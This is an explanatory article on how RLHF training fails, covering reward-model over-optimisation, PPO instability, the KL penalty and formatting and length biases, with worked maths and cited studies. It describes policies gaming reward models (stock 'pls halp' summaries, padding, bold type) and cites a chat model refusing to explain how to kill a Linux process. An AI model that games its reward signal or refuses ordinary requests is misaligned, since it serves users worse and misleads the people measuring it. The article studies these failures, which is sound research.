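# Why RLHF training breaks down: degenerate outputs, the KL penalty and reward models that are not updated with live feedback

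## What are the steps of RLHF, and what counts as a degenerate output?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which answers are better. It suits goals that nobody can write as a formula, such as helpfulness or a good tone. Developers collect comparisons between answers, train a second model to predict those comparisons, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Early applications were simulated robots and Atari games, and ChatGPT later made the method famous.

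The reward model only approximates human judgement, and training can also go wrong numerically. Either problem can make a competent language model produce gibberish, broken formatting, or fluent text that doesn't answer the question.

### From a pretrained model to a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Pretraining on web text teaches it to continue documents rather than answer questions. In an example from the online version of Lambert's RLHF Book, the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B was prompted for the US president in 2006. It gave George W. Bush, then went on to the governorship of Florida and the weekday on which 2009 began.

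The standard recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper behind the InstructGPT models. It starts with supervised fine-tuning. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. One copy of the fine-tuned model becomes the policy, which is the model that reinforcement learning will change. Another copy stays frozen as the reference model, which is used to measure how far the policy has moved.

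The next step is to collect comparisons. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 pairs. In each pair, one response is preferred and the other is the rejected response. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), a critical survey of the method, argues that ranking answers takes less mental effort than scoring them precisely and leaves less room for inconsistency, though it also cites work that found no better agreement between labellers on comparisons than on ratings. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

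### What the reward model learns

The reward model is itself a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Researchers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The predicted probability that a person prefers $y_w$ is

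$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If the preferred response scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the reward model predicts that people will choose it about 73% of the time, because $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and the loss is about 0.31. If it scores 1 point lower instead, the predicted probability drops to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss over all pairs, mostly by widening the gap when the preferred response already scores higher and reversing it when the rejected response does.

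The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to every response's score therefore leaves the loss unchanged, as does adding a different offset for each prompt, because labellers only compared responses to the same prompt. A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0, but the shift fixes only the zero point. If the comparisons contain no text of a certain kind, no pair in the data directly determines how such text should score, and its score depends on how the network extrapolates.

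### Training the policy with PPO

In the last step the reward model replaces the contractors. The researchers feed prompts to the policy (about 31,000 for InstructGPT, with no human labels attached), the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. The quantity it tries to maximise is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

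where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the reference model. The left-hand term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The right-hand term is the KL penalty. It contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another: take answers that the policy writes, and average the logarithm of how many times more probable they are under the policy than under the reference model. The result is zero when the two models agree everywhere, and positive otherwise. The KL coefficient β sets the exchange rate between score and distance; how developers pick it is a question of its own.

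In practice the deduction falls on each token. If the policy gave the token it chose a probability of 0.5, and the reference model would have given it 0.1, the logarithm of the ratio is about 1.6, and with β at 0.1 that token costs 0.16 points of reward. Had the reference model given it one chance in ten thousand, the cost would be about 0.85. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty expressly to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. (Most of their final models also had a separate term for predicting ordinary pretraining text, which was there to prevent losses on standard benchmarks.)

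They did the maximising with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which works in a loop. The policy samples a batch of answers, the reward model scores each one, and the KL penalty is subtracted from the score. The score arrives only when an answer is complete, so it doesn't show which of the several hundred tokens raised or lowered it. PPO therefore uses another network, the value model, to estimate at every token how much reward is still to come. A token's advantage is the reward that followed minus the value model's estimate, so it is positive when the result was better than expected. PPO then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with negative advantage, but only within a limit called the clip. With a clip of 0.2, once a token with positive advantage is 1.2 times as probable as it was when the policy wrote the batch, raising its probability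 further brings no extra gain. The policy then writes a new batch and the loop repeats.

The clip and the KL penalty both restrain the policy, but they measure its change from different models. The clip uses the policy that generated the current batch, which changes during training, while the penalty uses the reference model, which stays fixed. A policy can therefore take thousands of small, clipped steps and still end up far from the reference model.

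As of 2026, RLHF is one part of a longer process. The RLHF Book divides post-training (everything after pretraining) into instruction fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last is used for tasks whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics problems. RLHF still dominates preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning as a whole takes a growing share of the computing needed for frontier models. The book's basic recipe leaves the choice of algorithm open, so PPO is now optional in RLHF.

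### Three kinds of degenerate output

A degenerate output is one that fails as text or as an answer. The term covers several kinds of failure that look quite different.

The most obvious kind of degenerate output is incoherent or repetitive text, which a reader can recognise without seeing the prompt. For example, a policy asked to summarise an article about a flood might write "the river the river rose rose and the the" for two hundred tokens, or write one sensible sentence and repeat it until it reaches the length limit.

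Malformed text can make sense sentence by sentence but have the wrong overall form. The answer may stop mid-clause because the policy reached the length limit without producing an end-of-response token. It may also be a chatty paragraph when a program needed a table of values, or be in English when the question was in Portuguese. A simple automatic check will often catch these problems.

Other degenerate outputs are fluent but useless, and no simple check will catch them. The grammar and format are fine, but the reader learns nothing. Some are padded, such as an answer that spends three paragraphs on the importance of choosing a good paint before mentioning which paint. Others hedge, and Ouyang and colleagues list long, hedging answers to simple questions among InstructGPT's remaining mistakes. A policy may also give nearly everyone the same stock answer, such as a compliment on the question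 followed by advice to consult a professional.

Refusals can also count as degenerate outputs. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the same book, reproduces a well-known case from 2023 in which a chat model was asked how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program) and refused on the ground that harming processes or other living beings is unethical. Chaudhari and colleagues report much the same failure in the first Llama 2 chat model and attribute it to the model generalising too widely from training examples about violent requests. Lambert is more cautious about blaming RLHF, since the developers' guidelines for the training data and the instructions given to the deployed model also shape such behaviour. The same caution applies to fluent but useless text in general, because its cause cannot be identified from the output alone.

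Whether an output is degenerate also depends on what the prompt asked for. Repetition is normal in a song with a chorus, and heavy hedging may be appropriate in an answer about a rare drug interaction.

### When people label the policy's outputs

During a PPO run, the policy keeps producing text that did not exist when the contractors made their comparisons. Only some developers show this newer text to people.

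In offline reward learning, developers train the reward model once, before training the policy, and then freeze it. The policy still generates new answers at every step, and the reward model scores them, but no person labels any of them.

In iterated reward learning, developers sample answers from the newest policy, have people compare them, retrain the reward model on the results, and continue training the policy against the updated reward model. They may do this during a run or between runs, pausing for days or weeks while the labels come in. Chaudhari and colleagues consider the procedure effective, but expensive and slow. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the last two steps of their method could be repeated continuously in this way, but in practice most of their comparisons came from the supervised models and only some from policies trained with PPO.

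Live feedback means preference labels that people give on the current policy's outputs during training. These labels can be used in iterated reward learning, but iterated reward learning doesn't require them. For example, a team can stop training, collect comparisons for a month and then start a new round.

The word "online" has two meanings here. Chaudhari and colleagues use "Online-RLHF" as another name for the iterated procedure. Lambert calls PPO an online algorithm because it learns from samples it has just drawn, so in his usage a PPO run is online even if its reward model is not updated during training.

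### Two ways for a run to fail

Degenerate text can come out of two different failures, and most of what follows depends on keeping them apart.

Reward over-optimisation means that the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality people care about falls. Typically, quality improves at first, levels off, and then declines as the policy increasingly produces responses that the reward model rates highly and people do not. This differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. In over-optimisation, the score has stopped measuring what its designers wanted, so a policy can keep scoring highly on new prompts while its responses get worse.

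Training collapse happens when the optimisation fails. For example, the value model's estimates may go badly wrong, or an update may be far too large. The policy then loses its ability to write, and the reward model's score falls as the text gets worse. This can happen even with a perfect reward model. Over-optimisation is a separate problem, which a perfectly stable optimiser would not prevent.

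The literature does not always separate over-optimisation from training collapse. Chaudhari and colleagues, under a heading about training stability, describe policies that exploit the reward model and end up producing nonsense, then list RLHF's instability and sensitivity to its settings as a separate problem. The overlap is understandable because gibberish looks the same whatever caused it. The reward score is a better way to tell the two apart, since it is still rising when the text goes bad in over-optimisation but falls along with text quality in a collapse.

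## Why does a higher reward score end in worse text?

When over-optimisation ruins a policy's writing, PPO is working as designed. It finds responses that score higher, but the reward model gives high scores to some bad text.

Labellers compare answers from a handful of models, and the reward model learns which features distinguish the better answers from the worse ones. Its scores are informative for text that resembles those answers. PPO then raises the probability of anything that scores better than expected, so it reinforces overrated answers just as it does good ones. Overrated answers are rare in the first batches, but each update makes them a little more common and the next batch contains more extreme versions. The policy drifts towards text that no labeller has seen, where the training data has no comparisons to correct scores that are too high.

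### How a reward model can rank well and still favour nonsense

Suppose people compare three answers to the question of how to descale a kettle, and two reward models score the answers by counting four useful words: "boil", "vinegar", "water" and "rinse". Model A counts every occurrence, while Model B counts each word only once.

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a new one. | 0 | 0 |
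| Use vinegar. | 1 | 1 |
| Boil vinegar and water, then rinse. | 4 | 4 |
| Vinegar vinegar vinegar vinegar rinse rinse rinse rinse | 8 | 2 |

People prefer the third answer to the second and the second to the first. Both models score the answers in that order and give them identical scores, so their loss is the same. Training on these comparisons therefore does not favor B over A. But A gives its highest score, 8, to the nonsense, and only 4 to the best real answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A predicts that people would pick the nonsense over that answer 98% of the time, because $\sigma(8-4) \approx 0.98$.

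The policy can arrive at nonsense gradually. A sensible answer that contains "vinegar" twice scores 5 under model A, so PPO makes such answers more likely, and soon some samples contain the word three times.

Real reward models are far better than word counters, but they have similar gaps. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts and tested their reward models on artificial pairs. According to their appendix, the larger, 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred a correct summary to one with the people's roles swapped 97% of the time, but preferred a post's title to the same title pasted twice only 58% of the time. The smaller, 1.3-billion-parameter model usually preferred a summary with "What should I do?" added at the end, even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories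 rather than ask for advice.

### The over-optimised summaries of 2020

The same study was the first to clearly demonstrate over-optimisation in text. Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train several policies against an early 1.3-billion-parameter version of their reward model, varying the KL coefficient so that some policies stayed close to the supervised model and others moved far away. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the ones the original posters had written.

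Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the share that people preferred fell further and further below the share that the reward model predicted. In the end, the reward model tended to give higher scores to the summaries that people liked less.

How far the policy moved from the supervised model helps explain this. The machine-written summaries in that reward model's training data came from models within about 3 nats of their supervised starting points (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms), but the most heavily optimised policy reached 250 nats. For a summary at the task's limit of 48 tokens, that is about 5.2 nats per token, so a typical token was some 180 times more probable under the policy than under the supervised model. The study's final policies, trained against a later reward model, stayed at 14 to 18 nats.

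The appendix includes samples from the 250-nat policy. The summary of a tenant's post about a landlord who hadn't fixed a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" It continues with misspelt remarks about the effects on the lease and a coarsely worded demand that the landlord's behaviour change, and ends with "pls halp". Nearly all the printed samples follow this template. Another post was by a man who wrote only that he would like to learn gymnastics, but in the summary he "stubbornly postponees" his hobby and wants a policy changed.

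The study notes that the summaries still convey the rough gist of each post, but the policy had settled on one stock form that scored well for almost any input. The study doesn't test why it settled on this form, but more than half of the posts came from a single forum about relationships, where a grievance followed by a plea for advice is a natural summary. A reward model trained mostly on such posts could easily overrate both the grievance and the plea.

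A score computed by a fixed formula can fail in this way too. When Stiennon and colleagues selected summaries by ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary, quality peaked sooner and at a lower level than with their reward models.

Lambert describes a check that takes fewer resources, which Bai and colleagues ran in 2022. They split a set of human preferences in half, trained one reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of the two. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in that model's score no longer came with gains in the other's. This check can miss a lot, because any bias present in both halves of the data will raise both scores.

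### Two curves for the rise and fall

Measuring how text quality rises and then falls during optimisation would take an enormous number of human labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, whose score served as the "gold" reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold reward.

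"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used two optimisation methods, PPO and best-of-n sampling. Most PPO runs had no KL penalty, because adding one had widened the gap between the proxy's score and the gold reward. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, without changing the policy's parameters. Its KL divergence from the original policy is exactly $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so even 60,000 samples per prompt give a divergence of only about 10 nats.

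Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the initial policy's gold reward to zero. The gold reward then followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast quality improves at first and $b$ how strongly over-optimisation pulls it back.

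For best-of-n, the slope is $a - 2bd$, which is zero at $d = a/2b$, so quality peaks there at a height of $a^2/4b$. (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives $a/2b$, the distance at the peak, as the maximum score.) With made-up values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which is equivalent to picking the best of about 150 answers. At twice the peak distance, $d = a/b$, the gain is back to zero.

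For reinforcement learning the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, which gives

$$d^{*} = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^{*}) = b\,e^{a/b-1}.$$

This curve falls more gently and returns to zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. On this curve, a run whose quality peaked at step 1,000 would return to its starting quality at around step 2,700, even though its proxy score would be higher than ever.

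The best-of-n formula is better supported. The researchers chose it from data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra parameter.

Larger proxies did better. In the reinforcement learning runs, $a$ hardly changed with the proxy's size, while $b$ shrank steadily. By the formula above, a smaller $b$ puts the peak at a larger KL divergence and a higher gold reward. More data also raised the gold reward and made the decline less steep, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times was no better than training on them once. Increasing the policy from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters,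 the only two sizes compared, left the peak at almost the same KL divergence. The larger policy started from a better level and had less to gain.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing PPO with best-of-n, since PPO needs far more of it to get the same effect. Best-of-n can only return text that the original policy would write anyway, and it would need about $10^{109}$ samples per prompt to match the Reddit policy's 250 nats. PPO can move that far because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced, so it can reach text that the original model would practically never write.

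### Why quality falls and doesn't just level off

An imperfect reward model needn't make anything worse. Suppose that the proxy's score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, that both average zero, and that both follow normal distributions. The expected quality of an answer with score $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}.$$

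If noise and quality have equal variance, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 8 has an expected quality of 4. Half of the gain in score is noise, but expected quality still rises with the score. Gao and colleagues prove that this holds for normal noise, and approximately for small bounded noise, and conclude that the fall in quality they observed must have another cause.

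They think higher scores end in worse text mostly because the reward model is scoring unfamiliar text. In their example, longer answers are always better within the training data, so the reward model learns to favour length, even at lengths where more words no longer help. This explanation fits the finding that $b$ shrinks as reward models grow, since $b$ would then measure how well they judge unfamiliar text. But this is the researchers' interpretation of the curves, and they didn't measure the effect of unfamiliar text separately.

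The gold reward has its own weaknesses. The paper shows which answers a 12-million-parameter proxy selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Its top choice from 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Its top choice from 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which the proxy scored much higher and the gold model scored at −0.34, much as the theory predicts. But its top choice from 30,000 was a fluent, wrong answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The curves therefore show how a small reward model departs from a larger one, but not how the larger one departs from people, so real over-optimisation could set in earlier.

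### What newer reward models have changed

These experiments used GPT-3-era models. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-reward design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters built on the open Qwen3 language models. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward reached by optimising against each proxy.

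The peak rose very slowly, roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. On that curve, the first doubling, from 600 to 1,200 comparisons, brings about 13% of the total improvement across the range. The last doubling adds 150,000 comparisons and brings about 10%. The slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted practically as well, but growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted badly for every proxy.

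Aouad and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. Their simplified model treats the qualities of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. In this model, the gain over the original policy is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\min\{K, \log M\}}$, up to details inside the logarithm, where $K$ is the KL divergence allowed from the original policy and $M$ is the number of comparisons. With more comparisons, the policy can usefully move further, but only in proportion to the logarithm of their number. Moving beyond that point brings no gain and risks over-optimisation.

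So newer and larger models haven't removed the ceiling that limited preference data imposes. But the study covers less than its title suggests, because it used best-of-n and a mathematical reweighting of sampled answers instead of PPO, and its labels came from the gold model. Nobody has yet shown that the 2022 curve for reinforcement learning holds for current reward models under PPO with human judges. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model, so it does seem to apply beyond PPO.

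### Length, lists and bold type

A policy can raise its reward score with readable text long before its outputs become gibberish. Adding a list or another paragraph is easier than making the answer correct, and it moves the policy only slightly away from the reference model, which already produces lists and long answers.

The oldest example is reward models' bias towards length. Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether other people preferred the edited versions and whether the reward model scored them higher. When the edits made a summary longer, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model favoured the improved version 89% of the time, about as often as people did. When the edits made it shorter, people preferred the improved version about 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% to 66% of the time (the main text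 and the appendix differ slightly). Some of the preference for length is legitimate, because a longer summary can cover more of the post. After the researchers corrected for length, the preference for their trained policies dropped by about 5 percentage points but didn't disappear. Rafailov and colleagues found that smaller models rely more heavily on length, and that adding a length correction to training didn't eliminate over-optimisation.

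Formatting can also raise a reward score without improving the content. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) examined about 50,000 votes by users who had compared two chatbots' answers. The winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160, and 39% of the winners contained lists, against 32% of the losers. Because better answers might just happen to be longer and tidier, the study also used pairs that were identical except for one formatting feature, with 200 pairs for each feature. An unbiased judge would choose the formatted version half the time. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type in 89.5% of cases, and one widely used open reward model did so in 95.5%.

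They then measured how much biased data it takes to create such a preference. They started with UltraFeedback, a public set of answers that GPT-4 had rated, kept 71,600 pairs with clearly different ratings, and removed the examples that contained the feature under study. They added a few pairs that differed only in that feature, with the formatted answer marked as preferred, and trained a reward model based on Llama 3 8B on the mixture.

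| Biased pairs added | Bold version preferred | List version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

At 0.70%, the added data came to at most about 500 pairs. With 200 test pairs, the starting figure of 57.5% is close to chance, but 88% is clearly well above it. So few pairs were probably enough for the same reason as in the kettle example. The cleaned data had no bearing on bold type, so it didn't counteract the new pairs. Those pairs differed only in bold type, so the reward model could lower its loss on them only by scoring bold type higher.

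Policies trained against the biased reward model also learned to favor formatting. Zhang and colleagues used PPO to train a policy against a reward model that had been trained on both kinds of biased pair. This policy came to use more bold type and lists than one trained once on a fixed batch of answers ranked by the same reward model. PPO repeatedly generates new answers and scores them, so it has more chances to reinforce formatting that raises the reward.

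Removing every formatted example from the training data works poorly. The researchers lost 57% of their pairs this way and ended up with a less accurate reward model. They had more success with a reward model that gives separate scores for quality and format, trained with an extra loss that penalises any correlation between the quality score and the amount of formatting. This cut the preference for bold type from 89% to 54.5% with no real loss of accuracy on a standard test. But the method needs a function that counts the feature, so developers can apply it only to features they have already noticed.

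## Why does PPO training become unstable, and how is a failing run recognised?

PPO can ruin a policy even when the reward model's scores are right. Each update relies on several estimates, and the updated policy generates the next batch of training data, so an error in one update affects the data for the next. Once most of a batch is gibberish, the scores mainly rank one piece of gibberish against another, and the policy has little signal for relearning ordinary prose.

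### One score for hundreds of tokens

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) rebuilds OpenAI's Reddit summarisation project with open models and lists the reward for each token in one summary. The last token received 4.5, and the others received only their KL penalties. PPO relies on the value model to spread that score across the whole summary.

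Write $V_t$ for the value model's estimate just before token $t$, and $r_t$ for the reward attached to that token. The advantage is then

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t,$$

where λ lies between 0 and 1. (The general formula also discounts later rewards, but Huang and colleagues switched that off.) With λ at 1, the sum reduces to the reward that followed minus the estimate. Every token then shares in the final score, so a silly sentence in an otherwise good answer becomes more likely along with the rest. Such accidents average out over enough samples, but a single batch may not contain enough.

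A lower λ reduces this noise but makes training rely more on the value model. At 0.95, the setting Huang and colleagues used, the final score has a weight of about 0.08 for a token 50 places from the end and about 0.00004 for a token 200 places from the end. The training signal for the early part of a long answer therefore depends almost entirely on the value model's estimates.

Suppose the value model overestimates by 2 points at one position in a sentence. The advantage of the next token drops by 2, whatever that token is, so PPO may make a good word less likely and shift probability to words that don't fit. The advantage of the token before the overestimate rises by 0.1, so the policy also drifts towards phrasings that the value model overrates. Over thousands of tokens, errors like these can make the policy's grammar worse even though the reward model never scored the result higher.

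A value model that starts from random parameters makes such errors everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore initialised theirs from the reward model, which can already score a finished answer.

### Oversized rewards and oversized updates

The size of an update depends on the size of the advantages, and the Bradley-Terry loss puts no upper limit on scores. Huang and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave scores from about −3 to 12 on their validation data, with an average near 5. An answer that scores 12 by mistake changes the policy's parameters much more than an ordinary good answer does, and its oddities can spread in a few updates. Many PPO programs therefore rescale the advantages in each batch to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Rescaling removes the arbitrary units but leaves outliers in place, so some developers also cap the rewards.

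PPO's clip gives less protection than its name suggests. Let $\rho$ be a token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the batch. With a clip of 0.2, PPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big).$$

For a token with an advantage of −1 whose probability has risen fivefold, the unclipped term is −5 and the clipped term is −1.2. PPO takes the smaller one, so the clip has no effect and the token produces a large correction. Probabilities can move this far because all tokens share the same parameters and developers often make several passes over each batch (Huang and colleagues made four). A small change in parameters can then produce a large change in behaviour, and the damaged policy generates the next batch.

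Dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, causes a related problem. It makes a model assign slightly different probabilities to the same text on each pass, so the ratio $\rho$ differs from 1 before any update and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. Huang and colleagues turned dropout off.

### Where an answer ends

Training software processes answers in batches. The answers in a batch must have equal length, so the software fills the short ones with a padding token that the training loss ignores. Many programs use the end-of-text token for padding, so the loss also ignores the real end-of-text token and the supervised model never learns to stop. The policy inherits this fault, and it writes a decent summary but then keeps adding text until it reaches the length limit. Huang and colleagues recommend a separate padding token.

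The end-of-text token also affects the score. The reward model was trained only on its output at that token, so its outputs at other positions are meaningless. In one printed example, the outputs before that token ranged from about −7 to 0.2, while the valid final score was 0.65. If an answer has no end-of-text token, the program may read one of the meaningless numbers as its score, and PPO then optimises for noise.

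Their remedy, the "EOS trick", gives every answer without an end-of-text token a fixed score of −1. This penalises unfinished answers only if finished ones usually score above −1. Huang and colleagues shifted the scores so that human-written summaries averaged 0, but their largest reward model gave −3.4 and −4.0 to two summaries from a supervised model printed in the paper. An unfinished answer would have scored higher than both.

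### "Pattern collapse" in 2023

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, gave one of the few early published accounts of a failing PPO run. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese chat model with plain PPO. The reward score rose and the training loss settled, which looked healthy, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 found that higher rewards meant better answers.

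Zheng and colleagues named the problem pattern collapse, because the policy had settled into fixed patterns that the reward model overrated. Despite the name, it was over-optimisation, since the score kept rising. The problem couldn't show up in the loss because PPO computes the loss from the same faulty reward scores.

Three other curves did change when the reward score stopped matching human judgement. The KL divergence from the reference model grew, the answers became longer, and perplexity fell. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the policy is choosing between, so it falls when the policy concentrates probability on fewer tokens, as it did here with its stock phrases.

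The researchers then tested common fixes separately. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation made little difference. Capping rewards or advantages stabilised training for a while, but some settings that looked stable showed the same upward drift and would probably have failed later. Only a KL penalty or a bonus for keeping the policy's choices varied gave lasting stability, and the bonus was very sensitive to its settings.

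The combined recipe, PPO-max, normalises and caps rewards using a running record of past scores, then applies a KL penalty to each token. It trains the value model before the policy starts to change, and limits gradients and the value model's loss. It also keeps few old samples for reuse and mixes in ordinary pretraining text. A run with PPO-max stayed stable for 10,000 steps. On English prompts testing for harmful answers, human judges preferred the PPO-max model 62% of the time and the supervised model 5%, with the rest ties. On helpfulness, the figures were 44% and 30%.

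PPO-max is best read as addressing both failures. Training the value model first reduces noise in the optimiser, while the KL penalty limits how far the policy can exploit the reward model. Zheng and colleagues also found that a reward model trained for only 200 steps was about as accurate as one trained for a full pass over the data, yet gave unsatisfactory results under PPO, so test accuracy was not enough to tell whether a reward model could support a stable run.

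### What a better reward model does for stability

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent evidence on the reward model's role. The researchers used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no value model. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, eight in this case. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer receives that advantage. The researchers made only one update per batch, so $\rho$ was always 1 and the clip had no effect.

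This set-up rules out a bad value model and repeated passes over old samples as causes of collapse. Early runs with a 7-billion-parameter reward model still collapsed, and the researchers added stabilising measures one at a time. The table gives the training step and ArenaHard score of the best model saved before each collapse. In ArenaHard, another model judges answers to difficult user prompts.

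| Measures with the 7B reward model | Step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, corrected for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 |
| KL penalty, equal weight per answer | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 |
| KL penalty, equal weight per answer, bounded rewards | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 |

Giving each answer equal weight stops long answers from dominating the update. In the first run every token had equal weight, so a 10,000-token answer counted ten times as much as a 1,000-token one. Bounding the rewards means normalising them within each group and squeezing the result into the range −1 to 1. This added 400 steps, but the style-corrected score fell slightly, so some of the apparent gain may have come from presentation.

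None of these measures was necessary with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. A run without them peaked at an ArenaHard score of 91.04 at step 600, compared with 90.03 at step 500 for a run with all of them.

The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the 72B runs in these tests trained a different and stronger policy. But Wang and colleagues also trained one policy against reward models of several sizes. The 7B reward model made answers longer, while the 72B one kept their length much steadier. The researchers also found that prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often led to instability or collapse.

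Judging by GRPO's formula, a weak reward model can contribute to training collapse as well as over-optimisation, even if the optimiser is otherwise sound. If eight answers are equally good but the reward model's errors make their scores differ by a tenth of a point, dividing by the standard deviation gives those differences as much influence as real ones. The policy then takes full-sized steps in directions set by noise.

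### When sampling and training software disagree

Most large reinforcement learning systems generate text with a fast inference engine such as vLLM and compute the gradients for updating the policy with a separate training system such as FSDP. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that the two often assign different probabilities to the same text, even though they load the same parameters. For certain tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP gave 0.

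*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the gap to rounding. Most training uses a 16-bit format called BF16, in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. The two programs add numbers in different orders and round at different points, and the discrepancies build up over a long answer. In FP16, an older 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.001. Qi and colleagues report that switching to FP16 nearly eliminated the mismatch and made training more stable across several algorithms and model families.

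A few tokens can cause most of the instability. *LongCat-Next* (2026), which describes a model for text and other media, reports tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the sampling program and only about 0.01 in the training program. Such a token appears about 40 times as often as the training program's probability implies, and without a correction it gets about 40 times too much weight in the update. For the other tokens in the same answer, the two programs' probabilities typically differed by only about 0.001. The paper reports that collapse could often be traced to a handful of such tokens, or even one, and that the policy's word choice became much more random as the gradients surged.

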